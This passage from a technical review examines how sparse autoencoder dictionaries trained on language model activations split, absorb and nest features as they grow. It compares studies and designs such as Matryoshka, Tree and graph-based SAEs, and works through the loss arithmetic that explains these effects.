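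The larger dictionary has a latent that activates only on Brexit. Its nearest relative in the smaller dictionaries is a general latent for historical movements. He and colleagues take this as evidence that wider dictionaries learn entirely new features, not merely linear combinations of old ones. But a Brexit latent could also be a child of the general one, or a composition of historical movements, Britain and the European Union. The smaller dictionary also has eight latents for every dimension, so some weighted sum of them can almost certainly produce any direction. The important question is whether a few of them are enough. Inserting the Brexit latent into the smaller dictionary, as was done for "make sure", would have been a more direct test.

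The case study also can't show how quickly such families grow, because He and colleagues fixed the number of latents from each dictionary in advance. They took four times as many neighbours from the larger dictionary, which matches the ratio of the dictionary sizes. Four of the 36 latents are labelled "COVID-19", and the labels alone don't show whether these are copies of one latent or different parts of a split.

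*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses Gemma Scope dictionaries of up to a million latents to measure how reliably a latent activates on text similar to the text that already activates it. For each latent, GPT-4.1-mini was given 15 activating examples and wrote ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activated it. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of a million, so latents in the larger dictionaries failed to activate about twice as often. When people compared the new texts with the originals, they rated 79% of those that failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable, against 83% of those that did activate it, so the new texts were mostly fair tests.

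A narrow latent that matched a real distinction in the model should activate whenever that distinction is present. The extra misses suggest that some narrow latents in the million-latent dictionaries have boundaries that readers can't recognise, or gaps where other latents activate instead. The trend also held when Tian and colleagues controlled for how often latents activate, and appeared in smaller dictionaries of seven designs. But they did not match latents between dictionary sizes, so they can't say whether the unreliable latents came from splits.

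Their selection also leaves out many of the most interesting latents. They required 15 examples of each latent from 2 million tokens and dropped latents that did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples, which excluded 51% of latents in the 65,000-latent dictionaries and 79% in the million-latent ones. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about the rarest latents, where fine splits would tend to be. The million-latent dictionaries were also trained on 16 billion tokens and the 65,000-latent ones on 8 billion, so the larger ones had an eighth as many tokens per latent. Some of the unreliability may come from undertraining.

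Google's newer collection, Gemma Scope 2, also includes dictionaries of about a million latents for the Gemma 3 models, but the model card, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 instead. Researchers who use the collection still have to guess how much splitting to expect. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that a Gemma 3 model adopts, found no splitting measurement for its 65,000-latent dictionary. It assumed 2.5 latents per feature because measurements on earlier dictionaries had given averages of about 1.5 to 3. It then lowered the threshold for counting a latent to activation on 40% of samples, so that a latent covering only part of a feature would still count.

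## Whether feature families form trees

The evidence so far only partly supports picturing feature splitting as a tree, in which a broad latent branches into narrower ones that branch again. The links between dictionaries of the one-layer model merged as well as split, and some latents in the larger GPT-2 dictionaries matched several in the smaller ones. But those comparisons depended on similarity thresholds. A more direct test is to record which tokens activate each latent and check whether the sets of tokens are nested.

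### What a clean hierarchy requires

Zhang and colleagues describe a latent by the set of inputs that activate it, so whether latents form a tree depends on how their sets overlap. Suppose an animal latent is active on 100 tokens, a mammal latent on 60 of those, a bird latent on another 25 and a fish latent on the remaining 15. The animal latent has clean children if each child is active only where the parent is, the children together cover all the parent's tokens, and no two children share a token. In a tree, each child also has only one parent.

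Real latents can violate these conditions. If the fish latent did not activate on "herring", the family would have a gap. If the mammal and fish latents both activated on "whale", they would overlap. If the bird latent also activated on ten tokens about aircraft, its activations would fall only partly within the parent's. A latent for fishing boats would belong under both fish and boats, which is a merge.

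For a split between two dictionaries, Zhang and colleagues also require that the children overlap very little. Sparsity encourages this, because tokens shared by several children would need more active latents. A hierarchy within one dictionary is harder to achieve, because the animal and bird latents both have to be active on every bird token even though one might be enough.

Their definition of a feature family requires only that all the members are active together on some inputs. The mammal, bird and fish latents would come from a perfect split, but they never activate together, so they would not be a family in this sense. They might well be a family in the other sense, with similar decoder directions, as the San Francisco latents are. Finding a family of either kind therefore does not show that its members form a tree.

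### Families built from co-activation

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for families among latents that activate together. They trained their SAEs on text embeddings rather than a language model's residual stream. They used an OpenAI embedding model to turn the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers into vectors of 1,536 numbers, one per abstract, and trained separate SAEs for each field. Because an embedding covers a whole abstract, whereas a residual stream vector belongs to one token, two latents can activate together just because the same paper discusses both subjects.

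O'Neill and colleagues first compared dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, matching each latent in a larger dictionary to the one in a smaller dictionary with the most similar decoder direction. Some latents recurred almost unchanged, with similar activations and machine-written descriptions. Others covered part of their match's subject, and some had little in common with it. The team calls both of these groups novel, although the latents that covered part of their match's subject look like the children of a split. Matches were less similar in larger dictionaries, but the number of active latents per abstract also rose, from 16 to 32 to 64, so the effect of size alone is unclear.

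They then built families within each dictionary:

1. Keep only latents whose descriptions predict their activations well.
2. For each pair, work out on what share of one latent's abstracts the other is also active, and ignore shares below 10%.
3. Build a maximum spanning tree, which connects the latents by their strongest links without forming any loops.
4. Treat the more frequently active latent in each link as the parent.
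5. Remove the parents and repeat, to find finer families, and discard near-duplicates.

The third step rules out loops regardless of the data. If latents for bridges, landmarks and the Golden Gate Bridge all activated together, the method would have to drop one of the three links between them. The families' lack of loops is therefore no evidence about how the latents are organised. The 10% threshold is also lenient, since strict nesting would require the parent to be active on all of the child's abstracts.

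How often the children activate with one another is a more useful result because the method does not determine it. O'Neill and colleagues divided co-activation between parents and children by co-activation among the children. If a family forms a tree, this ratio should be high.

| | 3,072 latents | 6,144 latents | 9,216 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, median ratio | 10.99 | 11.75 | 6.87 |
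| Machine learning, median ratio | 2.44 | 3.50 | 1.22 |
| Astrophysics, latents in a clean family | 36% | 31% | 24% |
| Machine learning, latents in a clean family | 23% | 30% | 41% |

The astrophysics families look fairly tree-like by this measure, but the machine learning families do not, especially in the largest dictionary, where children activated together almost as often as they did with their parent. The difference may be because machine learning papers combine methods and applications freely, while subjects in astronomy are more separate, but the study does not test this.

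GPT-4o wrote a single description of each family and used it to predict which abstracts would activate the family's members. A family was clean if these predictions scored at least 0.8 on two measures of accuracy. The percentages in the table are shares of latents, not of families. Most latents belonged to no clean family, and the share that did showed no consistent trend with dictionary size. The typical family had five to seven latents.

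### A broad latent with holes

A parent latent also has to stay active on its children's tokens. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied cases where it doesn't, using the first letter of each token as a property whose correct value is always known. Bussmann and colleagues later used the same test and describe its steps. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's own activations to find the direction that represents a given first letter. They then identify the latents that correspond to this direction. The absorption rate is the share of tokens with that letter on which these latents are inactive and a more specific latent is active in their place.

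The probe shows that the model represents the letter on those tokens, so the error comes from the dictionary. For example, a latent for tokens that start with S may not activate on "short", because a latent for the word "short" also carries information about its first letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in hundreds of SAEs trained on language models.

Absorption breaks nesting between latents even when their concepts nest perfectly. Suppose a text has 100 tokens that start with S, and five of them are "short". Every "short" token starts with S, but after absorption the S latent is active only on the other 95 tokens and the "short" latent on these five, so the two are never active on the same token. A method based on co-activation would treat the latents as unrelated, but one based on decoder directions could still connect them, since the "short" latent's direction has to include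 some of the S direction.

A comparison across dictionaries can hide the problem. If a smaller dictionary has an S latent that is active on all 100 tokens, the two latents in the larger dictionary divide those tokens without gaps or overlaps. This would count as a clean split, although the larger dictionary has no latent for the general concept.

Bussmann and colleagues saw a general latent stop activating on some of its words as dictionaries grew. They trained a series of SAEs on a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. The 300-latent dictionary has a latent for female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". The closest latent in the 1,000-latent dictionary does not activate on "Lily", which has its own latent, and another latent has replaced it for "Sue". Someone reading only the general latent's activations might conclude that the model does not represent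 "Lily" as a female name.

In a much larger dictionary, with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.49 for a standard design called BatchTopK. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. Bussmann and colleagues also compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and found that most designs other than their own often did worse on their tests as the dictionaries grew.

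### Latents for labels that nest exactly

Labels for a token's first letters form a perfect hierarchy, because every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". Zhang and colleagues tested whether the latents do too, using 36 public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and about 169,000 tokens. To represent each letter or longer prefix, they chose the least frequently active latent among those that cover at least 70% of its tokens.

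The latents nested properly in only 0.8% of 58,104 pairs of a prefix and a longer prefix that begins with it. In 39% of pairs, including "w" and "wa", the same latent represented both prefixes, so there was no hierarchy to find. In another 29%, the prefixes had different latents, but neither latent nested inside the other in the required way. Random subsets of tokens failed to nest only 1.4% of the time, so picking subsets does not by itself explain this result.

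Part of the explanation is that the latents generally respond to a letter near the start of the token, even if it isn't the first letter. The latent for "b", for example, also activates on "getBean" and "listBox". Tokens that start with "tw" therefore tend to activate both the "t" and "w" latents. The 70% rule picks the less frequent latent, which puts "tw" under "w", whereas a tree based on spelling would put it under "t".

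The 0.8% figure depends on the 70% cut-off and on using a single latent per prefix, and a combination of latents might do better. Spelling is also an unusual subject, though Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with meaning, where latents for days of the week fell outside the latent for time.

Absorbing latents do not look like proper children either. In one dictionary of about 4,000 latents, the main latent for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with that letter. Another latent, for the fragment "st", accounted for 306 of them, but it also activates on "estanding". Across the dictionaries, nearly every absorbing latent activated on some tokens outside the parent's set, and about half of its tokens began with another letter. The usual description of absorption therefore oversimplifies many of these cases, which are closer to two overlapping concepts competing for the same tokens.

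How well a parent and child feature nest also depends on the dictionary's sparsity, which researchers choose. As L0 increases, the probability that the parent is active when its child is active rises from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99. At the lowest L0, the parent is inactive on many of the child's tokens. At the middle value, the two nest reasonably well. At the highest, the parent activates on so many unrelated things that it no longer has a clear meaning. The same model can therefore seem to have a hierarchy at one sparsity and not at another.

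### Training dictionaries to keep broad latents

If absorption comes from the training objective, changing the objective might restore the broad latents. Bussmann and colleagues did this with Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and required several prefixes of the list to reconstruct the input on their own. Apart from a small term that revives dead latents, the loss is

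L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. In the main experiment, m takes the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

A small example shows why this discourages holes. Suppose the activation vector for "Lily" is (1, 1), where the first number represents "female" and the second represents what is specific to the name. A "Lily" latent pointing along (1, 1) can reconstruct this vector alone, so an ordinary dictionary can leave its "female" latent inactive. In a Matryoshka dictionary, the "female" latent might belong to the first prefix and the "Lily" latent only to later ones. The first prefix then has a squared error of 1 if the "female" latent is active and 2 if it is inactive. The hole therefore adds 1 to the squared error of every prefix that lacks the "Lily" latent.

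The effect on first letters was large. At an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka dictionary's reconstruction was two percentage points worse and its training took about 50% longer, but one latent was usually enough to detect a first letter. On the children's stories, a Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had a latent that fired on female words without exceptions, as well as separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

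But nested prefixes don't guarantee nested activation sets, because nothing in the loss gives a later latent a parent or stops it from activating where all the earlier related latents are inactive. The order mainly reflects how much each latent helps reconstruction. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) obtained a rough version of this order from an ordinary SAE by sorting its latents by average squared activation, then shortened the dictionary by keeping only the top of the list. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed better than these shortened dictionaries but were harder to interpret.

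Absorption can also decrease without any ordering. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that applies to each latent and the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to its own. The penalty grows with the similarity of the two directions and with each latent's activity over a batch of tokens, measured as the square root of its summed squared activations. If a feature is present at strength 1 on four tokens, one latent covering all four has an activity of √4, or 2, while two latents covering two tokens each have a combined activity of 2√2, or about 2.83. An L1 penalty would be 4 in both cases, so unlike the new penalty, it doesn't favor keeping the feature in one latent.

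On Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents, Jin and colleagues' penalty reduced both splitting and absorption compared with BatchTopK, without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had even less of both but reconstructed less well. Since the language model was the same throughout, the differences must come from how the dictionaries were trained. However, Jin and colleagues warn that their penalty may suppress distinct features that have fairly similar directions. If Bricken and colleagues were right that real features lie in tight groups, a large dictionary ought to separate those features. A dictionary with less splitting may therefore have merged some features that the model keeps distinct.

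### Giving every latent one parent

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the tree into the dictionary. Its latents are arranged in two or four layers, and each latent has at most one parent, from an earlier layer. The SAE sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. Measuring nesting on a finished Tree SAE can therefore only confirm that a child is active only when its parent is.

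They argue that nesting is too weak a condition anyway, and give two examples from their own dictionaries. One latent is active on about 20% of all tokens and has no clear meaning, but many narrower latents activate only on tokens where it is also active, so it looks like their parent. Another latent responds to words about time such as "today" and "morning". Two of its apparent children respond to particular kinds of time expression, but a third responds to "Republican" and "Democrat". It counts as a child because the time latent is also weakly active on those words.

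So Cao and colleagues added a second condition, that the parent's direction should help to represent the child's concept. To test a pair, they train a probe to detect when the child is active. The pair passes if both latents' decoder directions are among the five in the dictionary most similar to the probe's direction. The "Republican" latent fails this test as a child of the time latent. Training encourages pairs to pass by requiring each layer of the tree, together with the layers before it, to reconstruct the input.

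The dictionaries had about 24,000 latents each and were trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Considerably more pairs passed both conditions in Tree SAEs than in TopK, Matryoshka or matching pursuit SAEs (another design meant to capture hierarchies). Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time. This low overlap satisfies one condition for a clean split, but it does not show that the children cover everything their parent responds to.

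Tree SAEs had many more dead latents than other designs. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the rigid structure, since a latent assigned to an unsuitable parent may never activate. They moved dead latents to other parents during training, which helped but did not solve the problem. Some pairs in the finished trees also failed the second condition. The constraint would probably cause less trouble if every latent had one natural parent, although the training method may also contribute to these problems.

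### Allowing several parents

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, argue that a tree is the wrong shape. Their adaptive graph SAE, or AG-SAE, lets a latent have no parents, one or several. It chooses a latent's parents by comparing whole sets of candidates. The parents in a set must all be active on most of the child's tokens, and their combined contribution must resemble the child's more closely than that of any competing set. The child must also reduce the reconstruction error further when its parents are already active, which rules out copies of the parents. The graph guides another round of SAE training, the method then chooses all the parents again, and the two steps repeat until little changes.

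Shen and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. AG-SAE found every feature and the correct set of parents for each. Tree SAE found the right parent for only two of the eight single-parent features and, as expected, none of the pairs of parents. An ordinary SAE also recovered all 24 features and reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but it didn't show how the features were related.

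On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, their final dictionary has 30,720 latents:

- 19,912 (65%) have neither parents nor children
- 3,715 (12%) have children but no parent
- 5,421 (18%) have one parent
- 1,670 (5%) have several parents

Among latents with any parent, 23.55% have more than one, which a tree cannot represent, but most have only one and would fit in a tree. The large number of isolated latents is at least as strong a reason to reject a single tree. These shares depend on how strict the criteria are. Looser thresholds would leave fewer latents isolated and probably add more parents.

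One latent with three parents shows what a merge can look like. It responds to references to an appellant, the party who appeals against a court's decision. Its parents respond to language about appeals courts, to forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and to names for the parties in a lawsuit. The child was active on 484 tokens and all three parents were active together on 448, with 442 tokens in common. But the child was active on at most 38% of the tokens that activated any single parent.

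The child's tokens are therefore almost exactly those that its parents share. This is strong evidence that one parent is not enough to describe the child, but it also makes the latent look like a composition, like "blue square". The child does add some information, reducing the reconstruction error by about 6% of the error with no latents, but the SAE may still have combined parts that the model represents separately.

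Shen and colleagues compared samples of parent–child relations from several methods. A relation passed if it predicted activations on new text, the child contributed to the reconstruction, and a language model rated the relation meaningful without being told which method had produced it.

| Method | Absorption | Variance explained | Relations passing all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, graph added afterwards | 51.4% | 66.8% | 40.6% |
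| Matryoshka SAE, several parents allowed | 12.7% | 68.0% | 25.4% |
| HSAE (another tree design) | 10.2% | 66.5% | 51.1% |
| Tree SAE | 5.1% | 66.3% | 18.8% |
| AG-SAE | 9.2% | 67.0% | 69.6% |

Tree SAE had the least absorption but also the fewest reliable relations, so reducing absorption does not ensure that broad latents get the right children. Its L0 was also lower than the others', about 41 instead of 50, which makes the comparison less exact. The result conflicts with what Cao and colleagues reported for their own design, perhaps because the two teams used different language models and tests.

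The first two checks resemble the criteria AG-SAE uses to choose parents, which gives it an advantage. The language model's judgement is more independent, and the gap was smaller by that measure. The language model accepted 77% of AG-SAE's single-parent relations and 69% of the ordinary SAE's. For relations with several parents, the figures were 75% and 58%.

Relations with several parents are also easy to get wrong. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and chose each parent separately, as a simple similarity threshold does. Only 35% of the multi-parent relations then predicted activations on new text, compared with 66% when the method chose all the parents together. Some of the merges in earlier comparisons between dictionaries may be unreliable for the same reason.

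### Hierarchies found and hierarchies imposed

In AG-SAE's graph of the starting dictionary, 3,125 latents had at least one parent. After five rounds of training guided by the graph, 7,091 did, so more than half of the final number appeared only after training had begun to encourage such relations. The share of these latents with several parents barely changed, from 25% to just under 24%.

Training may have created a hierarchy that the model lacks, by adjusting latents until they met the criteria. Or it may have uncovered relations that absorption had hidden, since a parent that does not activate on its child's tokens cannot pass a test based on co-activation. A single update that moved shared content from children back to their parents cut absorption from 42% to 28% and left reconstruction almost unchanged, which shows that uncovering hidden relations is at least possible.

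Experiments on the model's output give some further support to the second reading. For each first letter, Shen and colleagues removed the contribution of the most relevant latent and measured the effect on the model's score for that letter. The effect averaged 3.91 logits with AG-SAE and 3.23 with an ordinary SAE. Adding the latent's contribution also had a larger effect with AG-SAE. A broad latent that has regained its missing cases should behave like this. But the experiment tests single latents, not the links between them, so it can't show that the model itself uses a hierarchy.

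The shape of the regions where latents are active can also create an apparent hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial two-dimensional data with 12 partly overlapping clusters, none of which was a parent of another. For each cluster, they found all the latents that were active on every point in it and the region where those latents were active together. The regions for inner clusters covered 92% to 95% of their neighbours further out, while the regions for outer clusters covered only 70% to 73% of their neighbours further in. A latent with a ReLU is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so a latent that covers a cluster near the centre easily covers whatever lies beyond it too. A researcher who saw only the activations could have mistaken the inner clusters for parents of the outer ones.

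Ordinary dictionaries contain some meaningful hierarchies, even though they were not trained to. For each latent in the Gemma dictionaries, Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrowest other latent that covered at least 70% of its tokens, without using labels. When this covering latent was itself specific (active on less than 1% of tokens), it represented a more general category in 70% of cases. For example, a latent for news media covered the latents for Reuters and CNN. But for 87% of the latents that had a covering latent, it was much broader. The clear hierarchies were therefore mostly small and local, and they did not form a single tree for the whole dictionary.

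## Why sparse training splits features

The penalty that Jin and colleagues added and the Matryoshka design both reduced splitting and absorption without changing the language model, so the training loss must cause some of the splitting and absorption seen in large dictionaries. Toy models show how, because the researcher chooses the features and generates the activations from them, so the correct number of latents is known. If the loss is still lower with extra latents, or with latents that don't match the features, then the loss is responsible for those errors.

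### Sparsity favours latents for combinations

Replacing a broad latent with narrower ones that divide its tokens leaves L0 and the L1 penalty unchanged, as in the earlier example with four tokens, so even a small improvement in reconstruction lowers the total loss. Jin and colleagues attribute both splitting and absorption to the loss treating each token separately. The loss does not require the same latent to represent a property on every token.

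When features overlap, extra latents reduce activity. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, work through a case with two features, A and B, each either present or absent. An SAE can have one latent for each. Or it can have three latents that are never active together, for A alone, B alone and both at once, with the "both" latent pointing along the sum of the two feature directions. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. Suppose A and B each occur on 20% of inputs and occur together on 10%:

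| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, two-latent dictionary | Active latents, three-latent dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Average L0 | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The reduction in L0 always equals the share of inputs on which the features occur together. If A and B were independent, they would occur together on 4% of inputs, and the three-latent dictionary would still have the lower L0, at 0.36. An L1 penalty that includes the length of each decoder direction, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet study, makes the three-latent dictionary's advantage smaller but doesn't remove it. With perpendicular feature directions of length 1, the "both" latent adds √2, or about 1.41, to the penalty each time it is active. If A and B occur together on 10% of inputs, the average penalty is 0.34 for three latents and 0.4 for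 two.

The "blue square" latent is an example of this arithmetic, which also means that a growing dictionary can keep adding useful latents after it has one for every feature. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and a latent for any pair that occurs together would make activations somewhat sparser. Latents for the most common pairs would increase sparsity the most, so they would be the best use of limited room in the dictionary.

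### Counting bits instead of active latents

Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest judging dictionaries by description length, the number of bits it takes to send the latents' activations to someone who already has the decoder. In the two-feature example, a latent that is active with probability p costs

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input, and the costs of the latents add up. A rare latent is cheap but not free, so the third latent has to earn its cost.

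| | A and B coincide on 4% | A and B coincide on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| L0, two latents | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| L0, three latents | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Bits, two latents | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Bits, three latents | 1.51 | 1.41 |

The third latent shortens the description only if A and B occur together often enough. If each feature occurs on 20% of inputs, they must occur together on more than about 8.7% of inputs, which is a correlation of roughly 0.3. At 10%, the third latent saves only 0.04 bits. At 4%, it lengthens the description even though it lowers L0.

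This rule depends on coding each latent separately. A single code for whole inputs would need 1.36 bits in the 10% case with either dictionary, because both record the same four possibilities. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate coding by arguing that people need to understand each latent without keeping track of all the others. The rule therefore picks out combinations worth naming in a description, but it doesn't test whether a language model represents them.

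For real dictionaries, the paper uses a rougher estimate, L0 × (B + log₂ D), where D is the dictionary size and B is the number of bits for each activation's strength. A GPT-2 small dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 numbers directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. A dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, but naming the active latent would take about 2,000 bits, so the sparsest dictionary does not give the shortest description. (The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, apparently by multiplying two terms that its formula adds.)

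They also tested the criterion on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, by comparing SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. Latents in the widest and sparsest SAEs looked like whole digits copied from the dataset, while those in the narrowest looked like small dots. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes shared by several digits. In 2023, Anthropic had found a similar optimal size in artificial data but not in a language model's activations. MNIST is real data, though far simpler than text.

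The conflict between sparsity and description length is clearest in feature hierarchies. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Separate latents for birds and other animals give an L0 of 0.2, while a general animal latent that stays active alongside a bird latent gives 0.3. But if the bird latent is encoded only when the animal latent is active, the general and bird latents take 0.92 bits per input, compared with 0.94 for the separate latents. A loss that penalizes active latents therefore favors the separate latents even when keeping the general one would give a slightly shorter description.

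### Deriving absorption

Chanin and colleagues also prove in *A is for Absorption* that removing the general latent from its child's tokens lowers the loss. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short". Every "short" token starts with S, so the activation vector is s + w on "short" and s on other words that start with S. Chanin and colleagues consider a series of dictionaries in which a number δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

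| | Encoder vector | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent ("starts with S") | s − δw | s |
| Child latent ("short") | w | w + δs |

On other S words, the parent's activation is (s − δw) · s = 1 and the child's is 0, so the reconstruction is s, which is correct. On "short", the parent's activation is (s − δw) · (s + w) = 1 − δ and the child's is 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w

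which is also correct, whatever the value of δ. The total activation on "short" is 2 − δ. If p₁₁ is the share of tokens that are "short" and p₁₀ the share that are other S words, the average penalty is

p₁₀ + p₁₁(2 − δ)

This falls steadily as δ rises. In the earlier example with 100 S tokens, five of them "short", the total penalty falls from 105 to 100. At δ = 1 the parent does not activate on "short", and the child's decoder direction contains all of s. The reconstruction error is zero throughout, so nothing in the loss pushes δ back towards 0.

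The proof assumes that the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, that each feature always has strength 1, that the child never occurs without its parent, and that the SAE has no bias terms. It also assumes that the penalty ignores the length of the decoder directions. The penalty still falls if it includes length, even though the child's direction gets longer as it takes in more of s. The penalty for a "short" token falls at every step, from 2 to 1.41, and the total falls from 105 to about 102.

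The assumptions about strength and strict hierarchy matter more. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, each latent matched one feature. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the full absorption pattern. They then let the parent's strength vary. When both features had strength 1, the parent latent activated at only 0.22, and when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, it didn't activate at all. In another experiment, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent latent's activation was then 0.67 when the child was present and 1 when the child was absent. Absorption can therefore be partial, and it doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

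Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only this one series of dictionaries, so it does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead examines where training can end up. It proves that hierarchical concepts lead to absorbing patterns at partial minima of the loss, which are points that training can't improve on by adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder. In its example, one latent responds to border collies and another to the other three dog breeds.

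Chanin and colleagues found this mechanism in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with about 16,000 latents. The "starts with S" latent did not activate on "short", but a latent for that word did. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After they removed the S component from its direction, setting it to zero had no significant effect. This evidence is detailed but covers only one latent in one dictionary.

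### Which sets of latents are stable

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives splitting and absorption from a more general condition that any two latents must meet at a local optimum of the L1-penalized loss. Training should end at such an optimum, where no small change to the latents lowers the loss.

Take each latent's activation on a token, divide it by the latent's average activation, and subtract 1. The result is −1 when the latent is silent and averages zero over all tokens. Call the list of these values for all latents on token t z̃(t). For every latent d, a local optimum must satisfy

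−cos θ_d ∈ convex hull of { z̃(t) : latent d is silent on t }

where cos θ_d lists the cosine similarities between d's decoder direction and those of all the latents. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. For a single pair of latents it is simply the interval from the lowest value to the highest. In that case the condition requires the other latent to be active enough on at least some of the tokens where d is silent.

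Suppose a text has ten tokens, of which four are about dogs, and two of those four are about labradors. The "labrador" latent is active on 20% of tokens at strength 1, so its scaled value is 4 when active and −1 when silent. Let d be the "dog" latent, with a direction perpendicular to that of "labrador". Their cosine is 0, so the interval has to contain 0. "Labrador" is never active while "dog" is silent, so the only value available on those tokens is −1, and the condition fails.

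With absorption, "dog" is active only on the two tokens about other dogs. "Labrador" is now active on two of the eight tokens where "dog" is silent, and the interval runs from −1 to 4. Its direction has also taken in the "dog" direction, so the cosine is 0.71 and the interval has to contain −0.71, which it does. In the drawing, o marks the ends of the interval and x marks the value it has to contain:

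```
            -1       0       1       2       3       4
Hierarchy:   o       x
Absorbed:    o-x-------------------------------------o
```

No other angle makes the original hierarchy satisfy the condition, because the only available value is −1, which requires a cosine of 1 and would give the two latents identical directions. Splitting "dog" into one latent per breed also satisfies the condition when the latents' directions are perpendicular, because the breeds are mutually exclusive. Dorrell therefore regards absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". Correlation alone does not cause the problem, since two strongly correlated features can satisfy the condition if each sometimes varies widely while the other is absent.

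The theorem assumes an idealised SAE that can choose the best activations for each token directly, without an encoder of limited power. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a set of latents can satisfy it and still not be a local optimum. Dorrell checked it on a GPT-2 small dictionary of 24,576 latents, using about 65,000 tokens of text similar to the dictionary's training data. Among some 3,700 fairly active latents, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. French and German text and computer code produced violations, mostly hierarchies. For example, a latent for French loan words was active so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active on every token where a grammatical latent was.

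The absence of violations on ordinary text fits the theory, but the test is easy to pass. A latent that is active on 0.5% of tokens at a constant strength has a scaled value of 199 when active, and the condition never requires more than 1, so a single token with the child active and the parent inactive is enough to pass. Even a family that nests on 99.9% of its tokens can pass. The theorem alone therefore explains why strict hierarchies disappear, but not what happens to loose ones. The toy experiment with a 5% exception rate suggests that the same effect occurs in loose hierarchies, but more weakly.

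### Splitting without limit

Dorrell also concludes that, for most kinds of data, splitting would continue forever as dictionaries grow. Suppose two latents with perpendicular directions are each active at strength 1 on a token. A single latent pointing along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a total activity of 1.41 instead of 2. With enough latents, the training loss under an L1 penalty is therefore lowest when each token activates at most one latent. The unlimited dictionary that Gao and colleagues described would thus minimize this loss.

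The number of latents at which splitting stops depends on the number of rays in the data. A ray is a distinct direction from a central point along which activation vectors lie. When Dorrell trained 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm. The stopping point therefore reflects how the data points are arranged, and it can differ from the number of underlying features, since just two features that vary independently in strength produce a continuous range of rays.

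A single feature can also split because it has more than one dimension. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that such a feature must split when reconstruction has to be accurate and fewer latents can be active at once than the feature has dimensions. For a feature that fills a circle, keeping the squared error below 1% takes 32 latents if only one can be active per token. If two can be active, three latents 120 degrees apart reconstruct every point exactly. The feature is the same in both cases, so the split into 32 latents comes from the limit on how many can be active. The paper proposes applying the sparsity penalty to groups of latents, so that a feature can use several at once without an extra penalty.

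Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give an example in which the data have no finer structure for extra latents to represent. The data form two equally likely round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with centres 4 units apart. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing towards each centre. An SAE with only two latents learned roughly this solution over a range of penalty weights.

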